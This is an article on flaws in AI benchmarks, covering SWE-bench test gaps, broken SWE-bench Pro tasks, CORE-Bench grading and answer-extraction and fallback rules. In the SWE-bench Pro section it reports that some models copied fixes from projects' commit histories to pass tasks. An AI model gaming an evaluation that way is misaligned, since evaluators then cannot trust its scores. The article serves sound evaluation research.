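The researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task, then ran the gold patch and the agents' patches on them. If an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. In one such case, the task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test had values missing from both. An IBM agent's patch deleted the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the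 two lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test, but it fails when only x has missing values.

Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too thin in this way. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. The method can only examine tasks that at least one agent has solved, so the real number could be higher. The 2024 review missed these 26 tasks. A reviewer reading a test can spot an unreasonable requirement more easily than a missing one.

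They also found a fault in the code that counts the passed tests. When SWE-bench runs its tests, the test software prints a log, and a short program for each project searches the log for each test's name and result. This program does the same job as the extractor in a question-and-answer benchmark. In Django's logs, a test's name can be on one line and its description on the next, followed by "ok". The program took whatever came before "ok" as the name, so in one task it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362". The lists of tests that a patch has to pass contained such errors in 271 of the 500 tasks.

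More than half of the tasks therefore had a faulty list, but correcting the program revealed only 79 patches that had wrongly passed. Most of the wrong names probably did not affect grading, because the program would misread a test the same way when it made the list and when it graded a patch.

With both corrections, 169 patches in SWE-bench Verified lost credit (two of them had both problems). The 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard lost an average of fewer than four tasks each, or about 0.75 percentage points, but the corrections changed the positions of 11 agents. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. It lost seven tasks and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

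### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. These tasks also come from the histories of real projects but are longer and harder. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's web page, criticizes earlier benchmarks for often removing ambiguous issues. Scale AI kept such issues and added a list of requirements to each prompt that includes details of the gold patch a model might otherwise have to guess.

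The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of Claude. Lenient tests were a common problem, and the lists of requirements often included details that no test checked. For example, in one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both relevant tests supply an email address.

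The post also describes a task whose tests only accept a wrong program. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had an operator that should report whether a value is absent from a list. The maintainers first made it report whether the value is present by mistake, and they wrote tests to match. They later fixed the mistake, but SWE-bench Pro had copied the old tests. One test checks the number 3 against the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and requires "false", although 3 is not in the list and the answer should be "true".

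OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results on 8 July 2026 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI reviewed the 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing any of the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly.

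Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, these percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark. They are more likely to be too low than too high, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. The true share of tasks with low-coverage tests is especially uncertain. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. A filter that relies partly on traces of failed attempts will also tend to miss tasks that models pass too easily. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited the full set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, since a task with lenient tests is broken but solvable.

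The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of OpenAI's examples, which comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task is to write out the entries of a table of contents in a set format. The prompt specifies one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

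The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score would be impossible if models failed every broken task. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but only 531 are left after subtracting the 200 that the agent-assisted review judged broken, and 482 after subtracting the engineers' 249. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and 105 by the second. Low-coverage tests can explain about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. To pass the rest, the model must have met requirements that the prompt omitted or contradicted, by guessing correctly, knowing the project's conventions, or already having the answer.

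Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to the code. After it substituted another benchmark, The Decoder reports, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that prevents this copying, in which the agent has no network access and the project's history ends at the date of the issue. A model could still know the fix from its training, though.

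An evaluator who knows which tasks are broken can at least report a score that excludes them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should report such a score and publish its audit results, its checks for leaked solutions, and any hidden requirements that its tests assume.

### CORE-Bench and the result that was too exact

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the paper's code and data, installs the required software, runs the code, and answers questions about the output. The 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The reference answers are mostly numbers or labels that the benchmark's makers got by running the code themselves.

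In late 2025 the CORE-Bench team tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the team's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Opus scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and it scored 78%. He also noticed that the grader had rejected several correct answers. The team checked his findings by hand and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They accepted Opus's answers on eight tasks with grading problems and removed a ninth task, which needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works. These changes raised the score to 95%.

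The new scaffold raised Opus from 19 of 45 tasks to 35 of 45, and the corrected grades then raised it to 42 of 44. The second gain is seven tasks rather than eight, so one of the eight was presumably correct already. The scaffold made the larger difference, adding 36 percentage points, while the grading added about 18. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code is the only entry with a manually corrected score. Other agents may have lost credit to the same faults, so its 95% isn't directly comparable with their uncorrected scores.

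Some of the rejected answers failed because of the way the grader allowed for random variation. Many analyses involve chance, so the makers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time. For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the interval is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The factor t comes from a standard statistical table and is large when there are few runs. For three runs it is 4.303. The square root of 4/3 is about 1.155, so the interval extends 4.303 × 1.155 = 4.97 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Three invented sets of results show how much the accepted range can vary:

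| Results of the three runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.914, 0.915, 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.001 | 0.910 to 0.920 |
| 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 1.30 |
| 0.9153, 0.9153, 0.9153 | 0.9153 | 0 | 0.9153 only |

The grader works sensibly in the first row. In the last row, the three runs agree exactly, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. An agent that reports 0.915, or 0.9153000001 because its computer rounds the last digits differently, gets no credit. The grader is strictest where the paper's result is most reproducible. In the middle row, it is too lenient, since an agent could report an accuracy of 0.31 and get credit for reproducing 0.80.

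Getting the same result in three runs doesn't prove that the result is fixed. The makers of one task got the same answer three times while building it. Several strong agents then got the task wrong with no visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. Without this check, agents' failures on the task might have been blamed on the agents for years.

### What CORE-Bench v1.1 changed

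In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark. They used language models to search the logs of agents' runs for agents that were marked wrong despite having done the work properly, or marked right without having done so. They also read the logs of all the flagged tasks and tasks marked wrong themselves.

They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, such as the zero-width interval. Four were impossible because data or software had disappeared or the results varied from run to run. Three had unclear or mistaken questions. Only one had a plainly wrong reference answer, which gave the lowest value on a chart's vertical axis instead of the highest.

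Twenty tasks, including four of the 15, allowed shortcuts that led to false credit. One asked for the label of the blue line in a chart. An agent could guess it without running the analysis, because the plotting software assigns colours to lines in a fixed order. In another, the answer was the number of rows marked "TRUE" in a data file that came with the paper. Carlini had noticed only errors of the opposite kind, in which the grader was too harsh.

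Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39. They kept the prediction interval but added a small tolerance at its edges, so that tiny differences in the last digits no longer matter even when the three runs agree. The grader now also accepts an unrounded number when the key has a rounded one. If a paper's output contains more than one defensible answer, the grader accepts any of them. For example, one question asked for the p-value of a statistical test, and the code prints three.

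These faults went unnoticed for so long because early agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. When CORE-Bench came out, the best agent scored around 20%, and agents often failed because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software. If an agent never ran the code, it couldn't lose credit for a rounding difference or find a shortcut in the output.

On the new version, Opus 4.5 scores 90% with Claude Code and 82% with the team's own scaffold. The gap is now 8 points, or three tasks, down from 36 points. The tasks, the grading and possibly the run settings all changed between the two comparisons, and with only 39 tasks, the margins of error on the two scores overlap widely, so the smaller gap doesn't show that faulty tasks and grades caused most of the original one. The scaffold clearly still matters for some models. GPT-5.4 scores 95% with Codex and 51% with the team's scaffold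 on the same 39 tasks.

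## Extracting the answer from the response

A coding benchmark can run a model's patch, but a question-answering benchmark usually has to find the answer in a written response. The response may mention several answers, including ones the model considered and rejected. If the extractor picks the wrong one, a correct response is marked wrong even if the answer key is right.

### One response read eight ways

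Here is an invented response to the packet question from RedSage-Bench:

```
The options are (A) 84, (B) 52, (C) 60 and (D) 72. A 20-byte
header plus a 32-byte payload makes 52 bytes. The correct answer
is **(B)**, or \boxed{52}. Option (C) would need a 28-byte header.
```

The double asterisks mark bold type, and `\boxed{}` is a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a box around an answer. A human reader would take B as the answer without hesitating. The usual extraction methods don't agree on it:

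| Method | What it does | Result on this response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the whole response with the letter in the key | No match |
| Prefix match | Compares only the start of the response with that letter | No match |
| Narrow pattern | Searches for "The answer is" followed by a bare letter | Nothing found |
| First match | Takes the first letter in brackets | A |
| Last match | Takes the last letter in brackets | C |
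| Boxed answer | Takes whatever is inside `\boxed{}` | 52 |
| Option probabilities | Ignores the response and compares how likely the model was to begin with each letter | Depends on the model |
| Language model | Reads the question and the response, and names the option chosen | Very probably B |

The boxed 52 is correct, but a matcher that compares it with the letter B would mark it wrong. A wider pattern that allows for the word "correct" and the asterisks would return B. The last-match rule wrongly extracts C, but the released key for this question also wrongly lists C, so the two errors would cancel out and the model would get the point.

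### Fixed patterns

Most extractors use regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe the text to search for. For example, the regex `answer is ([A-D])` finds "answer is" followed by a space and a letter from A to D, and returns the letter. Regexes are fast and give the same result every time, but they only find answers written in ways their author anticipated.

The code for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts only "The answer is X." with a bare letter. Hasan and Lwowski found that their models often wrote "The answer is (X)." instead. The regex failed on 507 responses from Llama-3.2-11B, and 460 of those contained the bracketed form. Accepting both forms, and marking the remaining failures wrong, raised Llama's score on the same stored responses from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved it from last to fourth among the five models. The original 44.8% included some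 lucky guesses, because ScienceQA's grader guesses when it finds no answer.

RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores for every response (exact match, prefix match and regex), and its makers don't say which is official. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored responses. The table gives their results for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regex |
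|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged, a security model, often gives the right letter first and then keeps writing. It trails Foundation-Sec, another security model, by 79 points under exact match but leads it by about one point under prefix match.

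Re-scoring can do little when the responses themselves are unusable, as happened with GPT-OSS. It scored 25.5% with regex extraction, about what random guessing among four options would score. With the prompts and settings of Berriche and colleagues' common pipeline, it averaged about 85% on the same five tasks.

### First match, last match and boxed answers

When a response contains several letters, the extractor also needs a rule for which one to keep. MMAD, the yes-or-no benchmark about industrial defects, has 13 released versions of its scoring code. Eleven keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. Both rules give the same result when a model replies with one letter.

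Hasan and Lwowski also ran MMAD on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Every response contained a readable letter, so the non-compliance rate was zero. But the working repeats the list of options, and the first-match rule often took its letter from there. The model scored 78.4% by last match and 68.9% by first match, a difference of 9.5 points on the same responses. Last match agreed with the model's stated answer in all 1,666 responses where they could compare the two, while first match disagreed in 15.9%. Each question has only two options, so every disagreement changes the mark. The first-match rule must have wrongly marked about 13% of the responses incorrect and about 3% correct.

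Models without a reasoning mode can trigger the same fault. On one task from SECURE, another cybersecurity benchmark, Primus-Merged replied to 950 of 1,072 questions with an explanation or a copy of the options. The extractor took the first option letter it found, which in a copied list is A. Primus-Merged scored 11.4%, compared with 78.5% in the common pipeline, though that pipeline also used a different prompt.

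Taking the last match is the better default for reasoning models, but it fails when a model comments on a rejected option after answering, as in the sample response. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a response on which three extraction rules failed. Qwen3-32B ended the response with the text of its chosen option, wrapped in LaTeX commands, and gave no letter. A rule that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is" missed this ending and took an answer from the working. A rule that looked for the requested answer format returned the option's text, which doesn't match a letter. A rule that took the last single capital letter returned "C", a unit of measurement in the option.

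Jo and colleagues compared five extraction rules on three sizes of Qwen3 and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek's R1 family. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen3 model ranked first, the largest second and the middle one third under the narrowest rule, an "answer is" pattern. Under a rule that matched a wider set of phrases, the middle one ranked first and the smallest third. Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% on MMLU-Pro with the narrow rule and 68.4% with the wider one. On the word problems of GSM8K, it scored 3.3% and 89.6%, respectively.

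Extraction can also fail when a question asks for the incorrect option. A rule that searches for "correct" can pick up an option that the model labeled correct, and therefore eliminated, in its reasoning.

### Comparing option probabilities

An evaluator can avoid extracting an answer from text by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, as MMLU's original code does. This always produces an answer, so the non-compliance rate is zero. But the model can't reason through the question before answering. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which the hosted versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Berriche and colleagues tested don't provide.

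The two approaches can give very different scores, and neither is always higher. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% by generated text. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by text. For each of the other six open models, the two scores differed by about 5 points at most. On MMLU's computer-security questions, Qwen3.6 scored higher by probabilities (80%) than by text (57%), although that test has only 100 questions. An evaluator therefore can't convert one score to the other by adding a fixed number of points, even for one model.

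Some models are also biased toward a particular letter, whatever the question. On OmniMedVQA, a benchmark of medical images, Llama-3.2-11B gave its highest probability to "A" on 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct on only 29% of them. Its accuracy by this method was 40.3%.

The 2023 dispute over LLaMA-65B's MMLU score centred on the method. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was among the first to question the leaderboard's ranking of Falcon above LLaMA, according to Analytics India Magazine. Yao Fu, a researcher at the Allen Institute, then ran MMLU with plain prompts and found LLaMA ahead. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user blamed the way an old version of the testing software split text into tokens, and wrote that a newer version would give LLaMA-65B 63.7%. Hugging Face attributed the discrepancy more to the scoring method, and later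 updated the leaderboard's MMLU scores.

The dispute didn't settle how to run MMLU. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) complained that developers still reported scores obtained with non-standard prompts, citing a Google blog post about Gemini Ultra as an example.

### Language models as extractors

Unlike a regex, which only matches text patterns, a language model can use the meaning of a response to find the final answer. In Berriche and colleagues' common pipeline, GPT-5.4 received the question, the reference answer and the response, with instructions to copy the explicit final answer, ignore letters that appear only in the working, and not correct or improve anything. It then decided whether the copied answer was right.

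Human checkers agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 80 decisions in a random sample. In a second sample of 120, chosen for difficulty, it was right on 113 (94%). It sometimes credited answers that a model had never settled on, and sometimes missed answers buried in stray text. In one case, Llama-3.3 had to classify a software weakness. It named the correct category early on, then went back and forth between other categories and never chose one. GPT-5.4 correctly recorded no answer, whereas a search of the whole text for the correct category's code would have given Llama credit.

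An extractor of this kind can also reduce the error that later steps introduce. MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, uses a language model to extract the answer from each response before applying its fallback rule. Hasan and Lwowski found that the fallback added 0.9 points to a score with this step and would have added about 10 without it.

Calling a large model for every response is expensive, and Berriche and colleagues needed 486,620 calls. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models only to extract answers. The extractor should look for a single sentence that gives the final answer. The sentence can be the answer alone ("B"), a set phrase around it ("The answer is B"), or the question turned into a statement ("The packet is 52 bytes long"). If several sentences qualify, xFinder should take the one that follows the reasoning. If several qualify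 but there is no reasoning, or if none qualifies, it should return "[No valid answer]".

The training set contains 26,900 responses from a range of models. GPT-4 labelled each response twice, using different prompts. People then relabelled every response where the two labels differed, and all the mathematics questions. The researchers also reworded some answers and added or removed options to make the extractor less dependent on set phrases.

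The smallest xFinder model, with 500 million parameters, correctly extracted 93.4% of answers from responses to 11 tasks that were not in the training set, compared with 74.4% for the best regex-based framework. A regex that fits the responses can still be enough. Llama3-8B scored 80.2% on GSM8K with xFinder and 80.3% with one popular framework, but 77.0% with another and 2.2% with a third.

### How well extractors agree with people

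Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested these methods independently. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU, with four kinds of prompt. Four annotators then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option each model had chosen, or that there was no valid answer. The table shows how well each method agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

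| Method | Free response | Step-by-step reasoning | Required format | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex (18 patterns) | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | not used | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Annotators with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

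When models must answer in a required format, the regexes are nearly as good as xFinder, and both are close to the level of agreement between people. When the models reason step by step, all the automatic methods get worse, but the annotators hardly do. Molfese and colleagues tuned the regexes on real responses, but they can still fail over small details. None of the 18 printed patterns would find the B in the sample response above, because none allows for asterisks.

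xFinder's most common disagreement with the annotators was to return an option where they had recorded no valid answer. For example, one model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then finished with "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses of this kind, with a final answer that contradicts the reasoning, and 1,000 that argue for several options at once. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of the multiple answers as invalid. The smaller one marked less than 1% of each.

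The failure on contradictory responses is less serious than it appears from these figures. It is reasonable to grade a model on its final answer, and calling a contradictory response invalid changes the mark only when that answer is correct. The figurine response gets no credit either way.

A more serious fault is that xFinder sometimes answers the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote responses that didn't single out any option. On one set, the larger xFinder model still returned an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those options were correct. Guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time, so the extractor seems to have used its own knowledge. A model that avoids the question could then receive false credit for the extractor's answer. These inputs were deliberately misleading, however, and such responses are presumably much rarer in a normal evaluation.

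### Responses that end too early

Extraction fails when generation stops before the model writes its answer. RedSage-Bench's settings end generation at the first line break, which suits a model that replies with one letter. Qwen3.6 begins with a section of reasoning, and the first line break comes before any answer, so every response was empty and the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough room to finish, and removed the reasoning before extraction. Qwen3.6's average score rose to 85.9%.

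A limit on response length can do the same damage. SecEval, another of the cybersecurity benchmarks, allows five tokens per answer, but the service Berriche and colleagues used to run GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation code saved each error message as if it were the model's response, and the extractor searched the messages for the letters A to D. A few of those letters matched the key, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

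Someone would probably check a score of exactly 0.0%, but partial losses are harder to notice because they look like ordinary mistakes in the final score. Jo and colleagues allowed their reasoning models 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses ended before the reasoning was complete, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. For Qwen3-14B, the best extraction rule found no answer in 43.6% of these unfinished responses and a correct one in 33.8%.

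Re-scoring can't repair either kind of loss, since the missing text doesn't exist.

### Requiring a format or letting the model reason

Telling a model how to format its answer makes extraction easier. In Molfese and colleagues' study, a required format raised the regexes' agreement with the annotators from 90.7 to 97.9. But it lowered the models' accuracy, as measured by xFinder, by 1.7 points overall and by 2.5 points in science and mathematics. Accuracy in the humanities changed little, presumably because those questions depend more on recalling facts than on reasoning.

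Permitting only a single-letter answer lowers scores more for reasoning models, because it prevents them from reasoning first. Jo and colleagues ran their five models on MMLU with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores by 3.7 to 11.8 points, even though the evaluators then had to extract the answers by rule.

The wording of a format instruction can also lower a model's score. CyberMetric's prompt tells the model to always reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally in 404 of 500 responses and scored 4.0%. It scored 95.2% in Berriche and colleagues' common pipeline, which doesn't use the placeholder. Primus-Merged tended to continue the instruction text instead of answering. It did this less with random sampling, which CyberMetric's paper specifies, than when the software always chose the most likely token, as the released code does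 in practice. It scored 57.2% with sampling and 17.2% without.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, tried to separate a model's accuracy from its ability to follow a format. They divide the score by the share of responses in the right format:

estimated accuracy = observed score ÷ share of responses in the required format

If a model scores 30% and half of its responses follow the format, its estimated score is 60%. This assumes that the other responses would have been right equally often, which may well be false, since a model could break the format mainly on hard questions, where it writes more. Do and colleagues accept an estimate as reliable only if enough responses follow the format, and about 78% of their estimates met this condition.

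Even after this correction, the answer format affected accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral 7B averaged 58.7% when it had to give the option's letter and 4.2% when it had to give the option's text. For ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, the gap was 19 points. ChatGPT's MMLU scores also varied across seven ways of marking the final answer, such as bold type or double brackets, with a standard deviation of about 15 points (a variance of 235). Remedies including examples, repeated instructions and training on formatted answers reduced the standard deviation to less than 1 point. These models are old, and newer ones follow formatting instructions much better.

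Letting a model reason step by step can lower its score when time is short. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. Each entry had 30 minutes on one modest graphics card. Among the 25 teams that submitted versions both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the versions with reasoning scored 1.55 points lower on average. The reasoning used up time and made the answers harder to extract. Requiring output in JSON, a structured data format, lowered scores by 4.66 points among the 10 teams that tried both. These aren't controlled experiments, since a team may have changed other things between versions, but none of the top ten entries used step-by-step reasoning.

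An evaluator can also let the model reason freely and then ask for the answer separately. In Jo and colleagues' version, called Answer Regeneration, the model receives the question, its own response and the word "Answer:", with its reasoning mode switched off. The evaluator then compares the probabilities of the answer options or reads the short reply. On MMLU, every model scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher with this method than with its best extraction rule. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 82.1% to 87.1%, and the three Qwen3 models now ranked in order of size.

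This order is weak evidence that the method works, because it relies on an expectation about which model should win. Jo and colleagues cite it, but they have better evidence in a hand-labelled sample of 300 responses on which regeneration and the rules disagreed. Regeneration matched the human labels far more often than the rules did.

However, the extra call may contribute to the answer as well as extract it. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B regenerated them, so the stronger model probably added some knowledge of its own. The score was 68.9% when a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters regenerated them, which suggests that most of the answers come from the original working. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both steps.

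### Which errors fade as models improve

The choice of pattern makes almost no difference when a model reliably writes its answer in the expected place. GPT-5.4's scores under RedSage-Bench's three rules were within a point of each other, as were Sonnet 4.6's. For CTI-Bench, which asks for a CVSS vector (a short code that describes how severe a software flaw is), Berriche and colleagues compared a rule that reads only the final line with one that takes the last code anywhere in the response. Among responses where at least one rule found a code, the two rules disagreed on 30.4% overall, but on none of GPT-5.4's 1,000 and 0.1% of Sonnet's. The choice can still matter for newer models, since the rules disagreed on 53% of such responses from Qwen3.6 and 61% from GPT-OSS.

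Errors caused by response length are likely to last longer, because reasoning models produce more text for an extractor to search and are more likely to reach a length limit. The losses on MMAD and SecEval both affected models that follow formats well. Hasan and Lwowski conclude that as models get stronger, failures shift from the fallback to the extractor.

Answers with several parts also still cause scoring errors. Outside the contest, Sánchez and colleagues tested frontier and open models on the olympiad problems without the 30-minute limit. Their scorer compared a list of answers with the key line by line, so one missing or extra line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. They wrote a parser that removed formatting marks and item labels and unpacked answers written as a single line of JSON. They had developed it on an older set of linguistics problems, so they are unlikely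 to have fitted it to these responses.

| Model | Score before parsing | Score after parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

The scores combine exact matches with partial credit for similar spelling. Parsing raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points and GLM-5.2's by 14.5, but didn't change the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K2.6. It also moved Gemini 3.6 Flash past GPT-5.6 Sol into second place. Sánchez and colleagues then sent the two best frontier models to the olympiad's jury, which gave Claude a gold-medal score and Gemini a silver-medal score. If they had used the unparsed scores to choose, they would have sent GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Gemini.

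## What a scorer does when it finds no answer

Some responses contain no answer to extract. In each MMAD question, a model must judge from a picture whether an industrial part has a defect. Hasan and Lwowski quote a response that reads, in full, "The object is a nail." The options were "Yes" and "No", and the answer key has "Yes". The response describes the picture but chooses neither option, so its mark depends on what the grader does when it finds no answer.

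| Fallback | Mark for "The object is a nail" | Benchmarks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest option by spelling | Right | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA |
| Random option | Right half the time | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Default option | Right if the default is "Yes" | POPE |
| Mark wrong | Wrong | MathVision |
| Drop the item | None, and the item leaves the count | Some CTI-Bench tasks |

### How the fallbacks work

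MMAD's code picks the option whose spelling is most similar to the response. It uses a standard Python function that counts the characters two strings share in the same order, doubles that number, and divides it by the strings' combined length. "Yes" shares an "e" and an "s" with the response, so it scores 4/24, or 0.17. "No" scores 2/23, or 0.09. It shares only an "o" because the function treats "N" and "n" as different characters. The function can reject weak matches, but MMAD's code sets the minimum similarity to zero, so it always picks an option. Here it picks "Yes", and the model gets a point.

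When a scorer finds no answer and picks one of k options at random, it is right with probability 1/k. If it does this for a share u of the responses, and none of those responses contains an answer, the guesses add an expected u/k to the score. With u at 20%, that is 10 percentage points of false credit on yes-or-no questions, 5 points with four options and 2 points with ten.

Some scorers pick an option at random when a response to a multiple-choice question contains no valid answer. *MMMU* (2023), which introduced a set of college-level questions with images, describes this "as a remedy" and uses it only for multiple-choice questions. It marks open questions wrong if the extractor finds nothing. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) picks a random option if two regexes fail to find an answer. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice testing, also picks a random answer when a model gives none.

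*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gives every invalid response a fixed score of 0.25, the expected score of a random guess among four options. This avoids the variation that actual random guesses would add. The study had models choose an answer without seeing the question, and it justifies partial credit on the grounds that these odd prompts probably caused the invalid responses. It also ran every experiment with those responses marked wrong, and its conclusions held.

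In POPE, models answer whether a given object appears in a picture, and the grader records "yes" when it can't find an answer in the response. In Hasan and Lwowski's tests, this default raised scores by at most 2.5 points because the models nearly always gave an answer the grader could find.

### The 22-point gap on MMAD

Hasan and Lwowski scored the same stored responses to MMAD's 1,670 questions with the nearest-option rule and then with unreadable responses marked wrong.

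| Model | Share reaching the fallback | Nearest option | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

The choice of fallback changes Pixtral's score by 21 points and Llama's by 22, but does not affect the scores of the three models that always answered with a letter.

MMAD's prompt tells models to answer with the option's letter, but Pixtral failed to do so on 489 questions. It once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." A short length limit isn't the main cause either. When Hasan and Lwowski raised the limit from 16 tokens to 64, Pixtral still reached the fallback on 27% of questions and Llama on 33%, and the gaps between the two rules were 18 and 17 points.

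Pixtral's 21-point gain means that the scorer marked about 354 of its 489 unreadable responses (72%) correct. A coin toss would have been right about half the time. The nearest-option rule is right more often because it tends to choose "Yes", which is also the more common correct answer in MMAD. A random fallback with more options adds much less. On MMMU, the fallback was used for 27% of Gemma-4-E4B's answers, about the same rate as for Pixtral on MMAD, but it added only 4 points.

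### What the models had actually answered

Hasan and Lwowski's human labels show how much of this credit the models had earned. The 130 labelled responses consisted of 55 unreadable ones and 10 clean controls from each of Pixtral and Llama. For each response, the reader recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had chosen none or contradicted itself.

The LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with these labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.956, where 1 is perfect agreement. The formula for kappa is

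κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 127/130 or 0.977. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the two would match if each assigned labels at its usual rates without reading the responses. The reported kappa of 0.956 implies a p_e of about 0.475, since (0.977 − 0.475)/(1 − 0.475) is 0.956. An LLM judge can therefore replace a human reader on this narrow task, at least for yes-or-no questions.

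The model had chosen an option in only 23% of the 110 unreadable responses, but the nearest-option rule marked 72% of them correct. Across all 130 responses, the rule credited 65 that should have been marked wrong and failed to credit 4 that were correct.

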